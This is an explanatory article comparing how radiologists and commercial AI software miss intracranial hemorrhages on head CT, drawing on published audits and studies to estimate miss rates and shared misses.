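# Complementary errors between radiologists and AI that detects intracranial hemorrhage on head CT

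## What do the software and the radiologist each do with a head CT, and what counts as a miss?

Intracranial hemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull, is a medical emergency, and the usual first test for it is a noncontrast head CT. The scanner takes X-rays, which a computer assembles into a stack of cross-sectional images, and doesn't require the dye that some other scans need. The scan is quick, most hospitals can do it at any hour, and fresh blood looks brighter than the brain around it. A radiologist reads the images and writes a report. Since about 2018, some hospitals have also run commercial software that flags scans it classifies as containing a bleed. Radiologists leave some bleeds out of their reports, and the software fails to flag some scans that contain one. If they miss different bleeds, each could catch some that the other misses.

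Radiologists name bleeds after the five places where blood collects. An intraparenchymal bleed is within the brain tissue, and an intraventricular bleed is in the ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers inside the brain. The other three types lie among the membranes that cover the brain. Subarachnoid blood spreads through the thin layer of fluid over the brain's surface and into its grooves. Subdural blood collects further out, just beneath the tough outer membrane, the dura, and epidural blood collects between the dura and the skull. Many patients have several types at once. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) found bleeds on 331 of 2,153 emergency head CTs in Geneva, and 130 of the 331 showed more than one type.

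Even a small bleed can change treatment. Seyam, Weikert and colleagues note in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images* (2022) that doctors need to rule out bleeding before giving a stroke patient clot-dissolving drugs, and that subarachnoid blood from an aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery) can precede a second, often fatal, rupture.

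### From the scanner to the final report

When a patient has a head CT after a fall, the scanner sends her images to the hospital's picture archive, and the scan joins the worklist, the queue of examinations waiting for a radiologist. A copy goes to the software. Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, describe how the product from the Israeli company Aidoc works. The Geneva study, Seyam's hospital in Basel and their own Berlin network all used it. The program first checks whether the images are technically fit for analysis. A neural network then proposes regions that might be blood, and a second stage accepts or rejects each one. If it accepts any, the software flags the scan. For a different product, Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, a summary released by the US Food and Drug Administration,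 FDA (2025), reports 58 to 151 seconds from image transfer to notification.

Installations differ in what they show the radiologist. Some products move the flagged scan up the worklist. In Basel, the software did not reorder the worklist but opened a widget, a small window showing the suspicious image, on the radiologist's workstation. Other products send an alert and a compressed preview to a phone.

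Radiologists also read a scan in stages. In Geneva, a resident (a doctor training in radiology) is on duty around the clock and writes a preliminary report on every CT. The report becomes final once an attending (a board-certified radiologist) has checked and approved it. Emergency doctors may hear the result well before then. Radiologists in Basel phone them with the result before writing the report, and in the first year with the software they called about a bleed an average of 63 minutes after the scan. If someone discovers a missed bleed after the report is final, the radiologist can attach a dated correction, called an addendum, but the patient may already have gone home. In Berlin, two neurosurgeons reviewed the bleeds that reports had missed, partly to decide whether the hospital needed to contact any patients.

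Whether a bleed counts as missed depends on whether a study uses preliminary or final reports. The Geneva residents missed 12 of the 331 bleeds, but attendings added all 12 before the reports became final, so these count as misses only in the preliminary reports.

### What the regulator cleared the software to do

Much of this software entered the American market as a triage tool, meant to influence which scan a doctor looks at first. The FDA opened the category in February 2018 with Viz.ai's ContaCT. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) describes a device that notifies clinicians of an urgent scan. The device does not mark the original image, direct attention to a spot in it, or remove scans from the queue, so a radiologist still reads every scan as usual. According to FDA's *Product Classification* entry, the device gives no information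 from its analysis "other than triage and notification".

In practice, there is little difference between notifying and diagnosing. The Basel widget displayed the suspected finding, and the version that Kundisch and colleagues tested overlaid a color-coded map on it. Under the clearance documents, previews are for information and not for diagnosis. But a radiologist who has seen a colored patch over the left temporal lobe has, in effect, received a second opinion about that area.

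The category also affects what evidence manufacturers must produce. Under the 2020 rule, they must show that the software triages effectively, for example by shortening the time to review, and report how accurate it is on its own. They do not have to compare how many bleeds radiologists miss with and without the software. The rule lists use "as an adjunct for diagnosis", which is outside the intended purpose, among the device's risks. A hospital that counts on flags to catch bleeds its radiologists overlook, as a second reader would, is therefore relying on a benefit that the rule does not require manufacturers to demonstrate. European hospitals often use the same products under a different approval system.

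Some head CT software is outside this category. In June 2026, FDA (2026) cleared Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity under a separate regulation for image processing. This software outlines bright areas inside the skull and measures their volume. A physician should review the original images alongside its output, too.

### What an unflagged scan can mean

When no flag appears, the software may have analyzed the scan and classified it as negative. It may also have been unable to analyze the scan. In Berlin, the program rejected 46 of 4,992 otherwise eligible scans because of inadequate image quality. If the radiologist opens the scan within a minute or two, the software may still be analyzing it. Some scans never reach the software. Basel did not send it the scans of level 1 trauma patients, the most severely injured, because a radiologist is already at the scanner when those patients arrive. A bleed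 on a scan that the software never analyzed is not a software miss, but a radiologist whose workstation shows only positive alerts cannot tell why a scan has no flag.

A hemorrhage may be present even when the software completes its analysis and flags nothing. The label for one product, Rapid ICH, claims reliable detection only for hemorrhages of at least 0.4 ml, according to FDA (2026), which reproduces the label in a clearance for another company's software. A ball of blood that size is about 9 mm across, and many of the bleeds in these studies were thinner or smaller. Under the indications published by Innolitics for another product, CuraRad-ICH, the software is not to be used to rule out hemorrhage at all.

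Whether doctors know this is less certain. In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter about similar software that looks for blocked brain arteries, the FDA warned that providers may not realize the tools are for triage only, and that an unflagged examination may still contain a blockage. The agency returned to the problem in April 2026, when it refused to exempt several kinds of radiology software from premarket review. The company that petitioned for the exemption had argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective. As Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency answered that nobody may know the truth about an individual patient until the software's output has already contributed to a misdiagnosis.

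Where the software reorders the worklist, a patient whose bleed it misses may also have her scan read later than she would have without the software. Moving some patients forward makes the others wait, even though manufacturers can truthfully state that their software never lowers a scan's priority. FDA slides on queueing theory include a term for the mean delay for each patient whom the software calls negative.

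### The four outcomes for a scan with a bleed

When a scan contains a bleed, the radiologist and the software may both detect it, both miss it, or only one of the two may detect it, which makes four possible outcomes. Two studies give some idea of the numbers, and in both, radiologists reported without seeing the software's output.

| Outcome | Geneva, residents' preliminary reports | Berlin network, initial reports |
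|---|---|---|
| Radiologist and software both found it | 272 | 205 |
| Only the radiologist found it | 47 | 33 |
| Only the software found it | 6 | 29 |
| Neither found it (shared miss) | 6 | unknown |
| Known bleeds | 331 | 267 |

The Geneva column follows from three figures that Pedrini and colleagues report: the software missed 53 bleeds, the residents missed 12, and the software had flagged 6 of those 12. The Berlin column has a blank because Kundisch and colleagues asked neuroradiologists to review only the scans on which the report and the software disagreed. Nobody rechecked the 4,579 scans that both had called clear. Any bleeds among them are missing from the table and from the study's estimated miss rates, 10.9% for the reports and 12.4% for the software, so both rates are probably too low.

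The Geneva study could count the bleeds that both the resident and the software missed only because an attending had read every scan after the resident. The attending's report served as the reference standard, the judgment a study treats as the truth, so a bleed that the resident, the attending and the software all missed would not be counted. An experienced attending also checked the images that the software had marked and found no bleed missing from the final reports.

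A study that uses the final radiology report as its reference standard can't count bleeds that the report missed. Seyam and colleagues used this standard, so they counted a software flag as false whenever the report said there was no bleed. One such flag marked a bright strip 2 mm thick along the falx, the fold of dura between the two halves of the brain. They classed it under artifacts and indeterminate lesions. It may well have been nothing, but if it was a bleed, the study had no way to score it as one the radiologist had missed.

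These tables count scans, and a scan can contain several bleeds. If the software marks one and misses the rest, the scan still counts as detected. Pedrini and colleagues suspect this is why the software did so well on scans with more than one type of hemorrhage, flagging 97.7% of them. The tables also give every miss the same weight, so missing a chronic subdural bleed, which is weeks old, counts as much as missing a fresh bleed that needs urgent surgery. The Basel software flagged only 9 of 27 chronic subdural bleeds, which Seyam and colleagues considered acceptable for a tool meant to prioritize scans.

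### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Most studies summarize the performance of a reader or a program with three percentages. Suppose 1,000 patients have a head CT and 100 of them have a bleed. The software flags 90 of those 100 scans, so its sensitivity, the share of scans with a bleed that it flags, is 90%. It leaves 855 of the 900 scans without a bleed unflagged, so its specificity, the share of scans without a bleed that it does not flag, is 95%. It flags the other 45 by mistake, so the radiologist sees 135 flags, 90 of them correct. The positive predictive value, the chance that a given flag is correct, is therefore 90/135, or 67%.

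Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common bleeds are among the patients scanned. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2025) found bleeds in 38.4% of patients with major trauma and 9.6% of those with minor trauma. The imaginary program above, unchanged, would be right in 92% of its flags in the first group and 66% in the second. A radiologist who works mostly with minor injuries will see many more false alarms for each correct one, and may come to trust the flags less.

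In Geneva the software had a sensitivity of 84.0%, a specificity of 94.4% and a positive predictive value of 73.2%, so about one flag in four was false. The residents did better on all three measures, with 96.4%, 99.6% and 97.6%. The software still caught 6 of the 12 bleeds the residents missed. Its own 53 misses were the other 6 and 47 bleeds that the residents found. This overlap can't be worked out from sensitivity, which gives only the total each side missed. With the same sensitivities, the software could have caught all 12 of the residents' misses or none of them.

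Radiologists and the software each found bleeds that the other missed. In Geneva, the residents found 47 of the 53 bleeds that the software missed, and the software found 6 of the 12 that the residents missed. In Berlin, the software found 29 bleeds that were absent from the reports. No radiologist in either study saw the software's flags, and in practice a flag helps only if someone opens it and believes it. The Geneva attendings found the same 6 bleeds without the software, so it could at most have given an earlier warning. The residents also worked without seeing the software's results. Had they seen them, they might have found fewer of the 47 because of automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, override other evidence.

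## How many bleeds does the software find in scans reported as clear?

A hospital can run the software on scans its radiologists have already reported, to look for bleeds they missed. When the software flags a scan whose report mentions no bleed, a specialist rereads the images to decide whether there is one. At least six research groups have published such audits since 2018. In the five larger audits, specialists confirmed between about one and six unreported bleeds per 1,000 scans. The range is wide partly because the groups audited different kinds of patients and defined a miss differently.

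### The first two audits

Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, trained a neural network on about 37,000 head CTs and connected it to the hospital's live worklist from January to March 2017 (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018, *Advanced machine learning in action*). The network analyzed 347 scans that doctors had ordered as routine and moved 94 of them into the urgent queue. Radiologists reported a bleed on 60 of the 94, so the other 34 looked like false alarms. A radiologist who specializes in the brain and nervous system then read those 34 without knowing the purpose of the study and judged, with at least moderate confidence, that 4 of them showed a probable bleed.

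Four in 347 is a higher rate than in any of the later audits, but with so few scans, one more or one fewer bleed would change it a lot. The program was also crude by later standards. Its sensitivity on these scans was 70%, and it didn't mark where it detected blood, so the original radiologists had no specific spot to check.

In *Utility of Artificial Intelligence Tool as a Prospective Radiology Peer Reviewer* (2019), Rao, Zohrabian and colleagues at Yale ran a commercial program on a much larger set of 6,565 consecutive scans from six imaging sites. Radiologists had reported 5,585 of them as showing no bleed. The program flagged 28 of these, and three neuroradiologists confirmed a bleed on 16 by consensus. More than half of the flags were correct, a higher proportion than in any of the other audits.

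Rao and colleagues give the radiologists' miss rate as 1.6%, which matches 16 misses out of 996 bleeds (980 in the reports plus the 16 that the audit added). Those 16 misses are 0.24% of all the scans.

### Berlin, with disagreements in both directions

The two American groups reread only scans that the software had flagged and the radiologist had called clear. Kundisch and colleagues also reread scans where the radiologist had reported a bleed and the software had not, so they could count the bleeds that the software missed. They ran Aidoc's software on 4,946 emergency scans from May to September 2020, before the hospitals started using it. A little over half the scans came from a large trauma center in Berlin, and the rest came from 17 hospitals whose scans the center's radiology network reads remotely.

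The software's result differed from the radiologist's report on 162 scans. One of two neuroradiologists read each of these scans without knowing either result. They confirmed 62 bleeds, 33 found only by the radiologists and 29 found only by the software. The software had also flagged 88 scans that the radiologists had correctly reported as clear, so about one in four of its flags on scans reported as clear was correct.

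The 29 extra bleeds are 0.59% of the scans and 10.9% of the 267 known bleeds, and they add 12.2% to the 238 that the radiologists had reported. The miss rates for the software and the radiologists are easy to confuse in the paper's text, because 10.9% comes directly after the 33 bleeds that the software missed, and 12.4% directly after the 29 that the radiologists missed. The paper's table shows that the software missed 12.4% and the radiologists 10.9%.

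The miss rate was 10.9% in Berlin and 1.6% at Yale, although Kundisch and colleagues say that both audits used the same company's algorithm. Much of the difference comes from the patients. The Yale audit included every noncontrast head CT that met its criteria, and 15% of the reports mentioned a bleed. The Berlin study included only emergency scans, and 5% of its reports mentioned one. Many of the Yale bleeds were probably on follow-up scans of patients whose bleeding was already known, and a radiologist is unlikely to overlook a bleed described in an earlier report. Per 1,000 scans, there were 2.4 unreported bleeds at Yale and 5.9 in Berlin, a smaller relative gap than the one between the miss rates.

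The bleeds that the Berlin radiologists missed were mostly small.

| | Missed in the report (29) | Missed by the software (33) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than 5 mm | 20 | 16 |
| 5 mm or larger | 8 | 17 |
| Subarachnoid | 13 | 13 |
| Subdural | 9 | 3 |
| Epidural | 0 | 3 |
| Within the brain tissue | 2 | 3 |
| Within the ventricles | 1 | 1 |
| Several types at once | 3 | 10 |
| Next to the vault of the skull | 7 | 16 |
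| Along the falx | 9 | 3 |

The size and type are missing for one of the 29. The bleeds the software missed ranged from 1 to 18 mm, and half of them lay just under the vault of the skull. The radiologists missed more bleeds along the falx. However, Kundisch and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a bleed's size or location and the chance that either the report or the software would be wrong.

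Miss rates varied little with seniority. Neuroradiologists missed an estimated 10.0% of the bleeds in the scans they reported, general radiology consultants 11.4%, and experienced residents 9.8%.

Kundisch and colleagues don't give the number of scans by hour, so their paper can't show whether radiologists miss a larger share of bleeds out of hours. Of the 29 bleeds missing from the reports, 25 were on scans from evenings, nights or weekends, and they suggest that software could help most at those times. But the hours they class as out of hours make up 73% of the week. If emergency scans arrived evenly around the clock and radiologists were equally accurate at all times, about 21 of the 29 misses would fall in those hours.

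### How nine missed bleeds became four, and then two

When a specialist sees blood on a scan reported as clear, the report is not necessarily mistaken. Zia, Fletcher and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*, checked such disagreements case by case at a large trauma hospital in Melbourne. They audited 2,916 scans from September and October 2019 with version 1.3 of the Aidoc software. A language program sorted the reports into positive and negative. Aidoc flagged 20 scans with negative reports, and one neuroradiologist reviewed them.

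Ten were false alarms. Image artifacts caused six, calcium deposits two, and normal structures (the falx and a large vein) the other two. One bright spot might have been a small brain bruise or another dense lesion. The neuroradiologist agreed that the remaining nine scans showed blood.

Radiologists had missed a bleed in four of the nine scans. Of the other five, two were reformatted copies of scans whose bleeds a radiologist had described in a separate report, and three showed the blood that doctors expect to see after an operation. Two of the four patients with missed bleeds had since had another scan, which showed that the blood had gone. Of the two without a later scan, one had a small area of subarachnoid blood under the right frontal lobe, and the other had a trace of blood outside the brain on the left. The hospital issued addenda to the reports, and the emergency department arranged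 contact with these two patients. Neither had lasting neurological problems.

Zia and colleagues count only these last two as misses, which gives a miss rate of 0.07%. They describe this as orders of magnitude lower than in earlier work. But the radiologists also missed the other two bleeds, which were on the first scan even though the blood later cleared. With all four included, the rate is 0.14%, a little over half the Yale rate. On the hospital's 20,000 head CTs a year, that would mean about 27 missed bleeds, twice the 13 or 14 that Zia and colleagues project.

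The Yale abstract does not describe a similar check of other reports or surgical history, so some of its 16 bleeds may also have been known or expected. The neuroradiologists in the Berlin study did not see the reports, which protects against bias but makes it harder to recognize blood that the treating doctors already knew about.

### Rereading only the disagreements

Wismüller, Stockmaster and Vosoughi (2022) argue for this kind of audit in *Re-defining Radiology Quality Assurance (QA)*. In ordinary peer review, a radiologist scores a colleague's earlier readings, often of a couple of randomly chosen scans at the start of a shift. Most of those readings are correct, so the review finds few errors. If a computer first compares the software's result with the report, the reviewer can concentrate on scans where the two disagree and an error is much more likely.

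Researchers at the University of Rochester applied the method to 1,936 emergency head CTs and found 29 apparent disagreements (1.5%) between the software and the radiologists' reports. In six of these, the report did mention a bleed, but the language program had misread it. Among the other 23, a neuroradiologist found six unreported bleeds. Half of the software's flags had been randomly hidden from the radiologists. Five of the six missed bleeds were on scans with a hidden flag, but six is too few to establish a difference.

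The six misread reports added a few minutes to the reviewer's work. The opposite error would be more serious. If the language program classifies a clear report as positive, the scan is left out of the audit and any bleed on it stays undetected. Kundisch and colleagues avoided this by having a radiologist classify all the reports by hand.

The most recent of these audits is from Würzburg. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, ran a Siemens prototype on 2,960 scans from 2020 to 2022. It found 12 bleeds missing from the reports and raised 101 false alarms. The paper's table lists 15 misses for the radiologists, and the text doesn't explain the extra three. A single radiologist settled the disagreements, knowing both the report's and the software's findings. Someone who sees that software has outlined a faint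 gray smudge may be more willing to call it blood than someone who has to find it unprompted.

| Audit | Scans | Flags on clear reports | Unreported bleeds | Per 1,000 scans | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geisinger | 347 | 34 | 4 | 12 | One neuroradiologist, blinded |
| Yale | 6,565 | 28 | 16 | 2.4 | Three neuroradiologists, by consensus |
| Berlin | 4,946 | 117 | 29 | 5.9 | One of two neuroradiologists, blinded |
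| Melbourne | 2,916 | 20 | 4 | 1.4 | One neuroradiologist |
| Rochester | 1,936 | 23 | 6 | 3.1 | One neuroradiologist |
| Würzburg | 2,960 | 113 | 12 | 4.1 | One radiologist, not blinded |

The Melbourne row excludes the five bleeds that were already described or expected, and the Rochester row excludes the six misread reports. The Berlin flags exclude two disputed scans that the neuroradiologists could not settle.

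The number of flagged scans that reviewers checked for each bleed they confirmed also varies, from fewer than two at Yale to more than nine in Würzburg. Some hospitals would find almost no missed bleeds. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, the software found the one bleed that the final reports missed, but it missed 11 others.

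### Scans after clot removal

Radiologists miss more bleeds when bleeding is common and hard to tell from its surroundings, as it is in stroke patients who have just had a thrombectomy. In this procedure, a doctor threads a catheter into a blocked brain artery and pulls out the clot. Blood can leak into the damaged tissue afterward, and doctors want to rule this out before they start drugs that prevent new clots.

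*AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (Endler, Ouaret and colleagues, 2026) covers 495 scans that patients in Salzburg had within 48 hours of the procedure, between 2021 and 2024. Two neuroradiologists set the reference standard for all the scans and found bleeds on 197. The radiology reports had missed 16 of the bleeds and Aidoc's software had missed 8. But the software raised 46 false alarms, compared with 11 in the reports. Many of the 46 were blood vessels, or patches of surviving brain that looked bright next to the darker dead tissue.

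The study does not show that the software could have added all 16 bleeds to the reports, because Endler and colleagues do not say how many bleeds both the software and the radiologists missed. The software missed only 8 in total, so it flagged at least 8 of the 16 and possibly all of them. The radiologists could also see its results while writing the reports, but nobody recorded whether they looked. At least half of these bleeds therefore went unreported even though a flag was available, which is a different problem from a bleed that nobody has pointed out.

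The two neuroradiologists who set the reference standard also knew the software's result, the report and the patient's later course. A radiologist reading the first scan did not have that information. In some cases, the neuroradiologists could confirm a subtle bleed only because it had grown or a later scan showed it. All 8 bleeds that the software missed, and 11 of the 16 missed in the reports, were either scattered pinpoint bleeding in the damaged tissue or subarachnoid blood with no other bleeding.

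### Estimating the bleeds that both missed

An audit that rereads only disagreements can't find a bleed that every reader missed, including any in the 4,579 Berlin scans that nobody rechecked. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three programs assessed 3,902 scans, and nobody rechecked the 3,517 that all five called negative. Adding the programs did reduce the number of shared misses, because at least one of them found eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed.

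The radiologists' measured miss rate depends on how good the software is. An audit using a program that never flagged anything would find no missed bleeds. The Würzburg group tried two versions of their prototype on the same 996 scans. The newer one detected 91 of 103 known bleeds, and the older one detected 80. An audit using the older version would have had fewer chances to catch the radiologists' mistakes, so their measured miss rate might have been lower.

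Rereading every scan would solve the problem, and Zia and colleagues did this in the second part of their study. A neuroradiologist reread 1,446 scans from the following two months and found 30 bleeds that the software had not flagged. The paper does not report how many of the 30 were also missing from the original reports, which would be the number that both the software and the radiologists missed.

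Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate the number of bleeds without a full rereading of the scans. Ecologists catch some of the fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch are marked, the first catch probably took about half the fish in the lake. Here, the two catches are the bleeds found by the radiologists and those found by the software.

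In Berlin, the software found 234 bleeds, and the radiologists had reported 205 of these, or 87.6%. Suppose that they also reported 87.6% of the bleeds that the software missed. They reported 33 of those, so there must have been 33 / 0.876, or about 37.7, in total. The difference, a little under 5, is the estimated number of bleeds that both missed. The same result comes from a shorter formula:

shared misses ≈ (found only by radiologists × found only by software) / found by both = (33 × 29) / 205 ≈ 4.7

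Including the bleeds that both the reports and the software missed raises the total from 267 to about 272. The reports' miss rate rises from 10.9% to 12.4%, and the software's from 12.4% to 13.9%. Given chance alone, the true number of shared misses could be anywhere from zero to about ten.

Kundisch and colleagues did not make this calculation. They considered the chance that a neuroradiologist would overturn a result "vanishingly small" when the report and the software agreed, so they treated their miss rates as close to the real ones. Five bleeds in 4,579 scans is about one in 1,000, which fits their description. But a hospital that wants to know how many bleeds are missed by both the report and the software should compare the five with the other misses. By this estimate, both missed one bleed for every six that only the software found.

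The estimate assumes, probably wrongly, that radiologists and the software miss bleeds independently. That would require a bleed the software missed to be no harder for a radiologist to see than one it found. But a 2 mm smear of blood against the skull is hard for both to detect. When some bleeds are hard for both, they miss the same ones more often than independence predicts, and the estimate is too low.

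The Geneva study provides a check on the formula, because the attendings' reports there revealed the bleeds that both the residents and the software had missed. The formula predicts one such bleed (47 × 6 / 272), but Pedrini and colleagues found six. If the Berlin estimate of five were too low by the same factor, the radiologists and the software would both have missed about 27 bleeds, almost as many as the 29 that the software found. This is a rough guess based on a handful of Geneva bleeds and on residents' preliminary reports. Still, five looks more like a minimum than a best estimate.

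*Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* compared general radiologists' original reports with an expert consensus. The reports missed about 12% of the bleeds (a sensitivity of 88%), and the software missed 8%. The reports' miss rate is close to the adjusted Berlin figure, but the agreement may be partly luck, because the two studies had different patients and this one also counted old subdural bleeds and pinpoint bleeding.

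### Bleeds found and harm prevented

An unreported bleed matters to the patient if knowing about it would have changed the treatment for the better. None of the audits compared the health of patients whose missed bleeds were found in time with that of patients whose bleeds were not. They only describe what happened to the patients.

The fullest account of what happened to patients with missed bleeds comes from Berlin. More than seven months after the scans, the two neurosurgeons decided whether any of the 29 patients needed follow-up. By then, two had died of unrelated causes. Six had come back after further falls, and their new scans showed the old blood being absorbed. An MRI during the original hospital stay had revealed one patient's small subarachnoid bleed. Another patient was already under observation for a cavernoma, a cluster of abnormal blood vessels, in the brainstem. Sixteen had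 small subdural or subarachnoid bleeds, and the hospital would normally have kept them under observation for one to three days. Five of the 16 were taking anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, and their doctors would have considered pausing these for about four weeks. The hospital contacted only one patient, a young man with a minor bleed, and invited him for an MRI at the prompting of his employer's liability insurer. These descriptions cover 26 or 27 of the 29 patients.

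The paper doesn't describe any patient who was harmed by a missed bleed, but for the group of 16 it reports only what doctors would have done, not how the patients fared. Even if all 29 patients had recovered fully, the group would be too small to rule out serious harm from as many as one in ten missed bleeds.

The bleeds that radiologists overlook seem to be milder than average. Among 171 patients with confirmed bleeds at the main Berlin hospital, 31 needed surgery and 29 died in the hospital. *Expert-level detection of acute intracranial hemorrhage on head computed tomography* (Kuo, Häne and colleagues, 2019) tested a research program that also found bleeds radiologists had missed. According to Radiology Business' *AI rivals radiologists in finding brain hemorrhages*, five bleeds that the program detected and at least two of four radiologists missed were very small. The researchers thought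 these were more likely to remain stable than to cause serious illness or death, but said a hemorrhage could expand.

Arbabshirani and colleagues did not settle whether doctors could usefully have acted on the four probable bleeds at Geisinger. The same paper describes an 88-year-old woman who was taking the anticoagulant warfarin and had been confused for a week. The program moved her routine outpatient scan up the queue, and a radiologist read it within 39 minutes and reported a bleed. The hospital reversed the anticoagulant, and the bleed did not grow. She probably benefited because the software got her scan read sooner, but the radiologist saw the bleed without its help, so her case is no evidence that software prevents harm by catching bleeds that radiologists miss.

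Finding more small bleeds also has drawbacks. Patients may spend days in the hospital for a bleed that would have cleared by itself. Kundisch and colleagues acknowledge a dispute over whether people with mild head injuries need such care, but most specialists they cite favor monitoring because a small bleed can grow, especially in someone on anticoagulants.

In Salzburg the benefits and harms of acting on a flag are more closely matched, because nearly all the patients needed drugs to prevent new clots, and starting early is associated with better results if there is no bleeding. Five of the 16 bleeds missing from the reports were pinpoint bleeding alone, which Endler and colleagues note does not necessarily rule out an early start. Six were subarachnoid blood alone, for which there is little evidence on when to begin treatment. Delaying the drugs after every flag would have protected some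 patients from a dangerous bleed, but also delayed treatment after 46 scans that showed no bleeding.

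## Do radiologists and the software miss the same bleeds?

The estimate of five shared misses in Berlin assumes that radiologists and the software miss bleeds independently. Kundisch and colleagues could not test this, because in their study a neuroradiologist reread a scan only if the report and the software disagreed about it. In a few other studies, another reader checked scans that both had called clear and found some shared misses. In Geneva and Stockholm, radiologists and the software missed the same bleeds two to three times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. A study in Moscow found no shared misses, but it had too few misses to support its conclusion that the two make entirely different errors.

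### Expected and observed shared misses

Suppose radiologists miss 10 of 100 bleeds and the software misses 20. If the bleeds that radiologists miss are no harder for the software than any others, the software should miss 20% of those 10, which makes two shared misses. In general:

expected shared misses = (report misses × software misses) / all bleeds

If the number of bleeds missed by both radiologists and the software is well above what independent errors would produce, the same bleeds are hard for both. If it is well below, the software does best on the bleeds that radiologists overlook, which is what a hospital would want from a second reader.

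The formula divides by the number of scans with a bleed because only those scans can have a missed bleed. Dividing by all scans would make the expected number of shared misses too small and exaggerate any overlap. In Geneva, it would lower the expected number from 1.9 to 0.3.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose the same comparison for hospitals that want a large language model to check doctors' diagnoses. In their worked example, the doctors are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. Independent errors would coincide in 0.71% of the cases, but the two are wrong together in 1.5%, or 2.1 times as many. (They divide by all cases, because a doctor can get any diagnosis wrong.)

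A radiologist and the software can miss the same bleeds even if neither influences the other. For example, if 80 of 100 bleeds are obvious and 20 are faint, each might find all the obvious ones and half of the faint ones. Each would then miss 10 bleeds, and if their misses among the faint bleeds are independent, about 5 would be the same. Multiplying their overall miss rates of 10% predicts only one shared miss, because it treats all 100 bleeds as equally hard to detect.

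Systems developed independently can still fail on the same inputs. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A neural network and a human eye may have less in common than 27 programmers do, but some inputs are hard for almost any system. In screening mammography, lesions that radiologists find difficult tend to be difficult for AI as well.

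The Salzburg scans, taken after clot removal, show how this can happen with bleeds. The actual overlap is unknown, but Endler and colleagues break the misses down by type. The software missed 5 of the 31 bleeds that were only scattered pinpoints, 3 of the 73 that were only subarachnoid, and none of the other 93. The radiologists' reports missed 5, 6 and 5 in the same three groups. The formula for independent misses predicts 0.65 shared misses when applied to all 197 bleeds together, and 1.05 when applied to each type separately and summed. The expected overlap rises by more than half because both did badly on pinpoint bleeding. Bleeds of one type also differ in size and brightness, which could raise it further.

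### Six shared misses in Geneva

The Geneva study is a clean test because the software's results could not have affected the readers. Pedrini and colleagues sent the results to a separate research archive that neither the residents nor the attendings could open, and the lead researcher did not receive them until six months after data collection. Of the 331 bleeds, the residents missed 12, the software missed 53, and both missed the same six. If the misses were independent, we would expect 1.9 shared misses (12 × 53 / 331), and six or more would occur in only about one such study in 180.

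The software missed 15% of the bleeds that the residents found (47 of 319) and 50% of the bleeds that the residents missed (6 of 12). Because the second percentage is based on only 12 bleeds, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 79%, but even the low end of that range is above 15%.

The six bleeds that both the residents and the software missed were all small. Four were patches of subarachnoid blood and two were fresh subdural bleeds 2 to 5 mm thick. The software caught the other half of the residents' misses: three subarachnoid bleeds, one thin subdural bleed, some blood left over from an operation and, more surprisingly, a fairly large 12 mm bleed in the brain tissue.

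Part of the overlap arises because both the software and the residents missed a larger share of the bleeds confined to one place in the head. Of these 143 bleeds, the software missed 44 and the residents missed 9. Of the 188 bleeds at several sites, the software missed 9 and the residents missed 3. Calculating the expected number of shared misses separately for these two groups raises it from 1.9 to 2.9, and calculating it by bleed type instead raises it to 2.6, but both figures are still below the actual six. Size might explain more of the difference, but the paper gives sizes for only some of the missed bleeds and for none of those that both readers found.

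The reference standard could distort this result in either direction. The figures exclude any bleed that the attending also overlooked, and counting one would add a shared miss but barely change the expected number of shared misses.

However, a shared miss in Geneva is by definition a scan on which only the attending saw blood. Pedrini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody followed up the cases in which the attending and the software disagreed. If an attending mistook a calcification for blood, the study would wrongly count a miss for both the resident and the software. If two of the six shared misses were such mistakes, four would remain against 1.6 expected, and chance alone would produce that about one time in 20. The Geneva evidence alone is therefore only suggestive.

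### Stockholm, where five readers saw each scan

*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* provides a second test, using scans from August to December 2022 at a Stockholm hospital that used none of the three products at the time. The on-call radiologist, usually a resident, read each scan first, and a board-certified radiologist read it again within a few days. The researchers later had the companies run their software on the same scans. Aidoc agreed to be named, but the other two companies asked to stay anonymous, so their products appear as A and B.

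One of the researchers then reviewed the images of every scan that any of the five had called positive or uncertain, and a neuroradiologist settled the doubtful ones. They confirmed 176 bleeds. The first reader had missed 24 of these, and Aidoc's software had missed 17. If their misses were independent, they would both have missed about 2.3 bleeds on average. They both missed seven, which would happen by chance in about one study in 350. The second radiologist had found five of the seven, and only product A or B had found the other two.

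Product B's misses overlapped far more with the first reader's. It missed 64 bleeds, and the first reader also missed 21 of them. If the misses were independent, the expected overlap would be 8.7, and the chance of one this large would be less than one in a million. Most of the bleeds Product B could find were ones that a resident could find too. It found 64% of all the bleeds, and at that rate it would have caught about 15 of the first reader's 24 misses, but it caught three.

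The overlap for product A can't be calculated, because the paper's tables disagree about how many of the radiologists' misses it detected.

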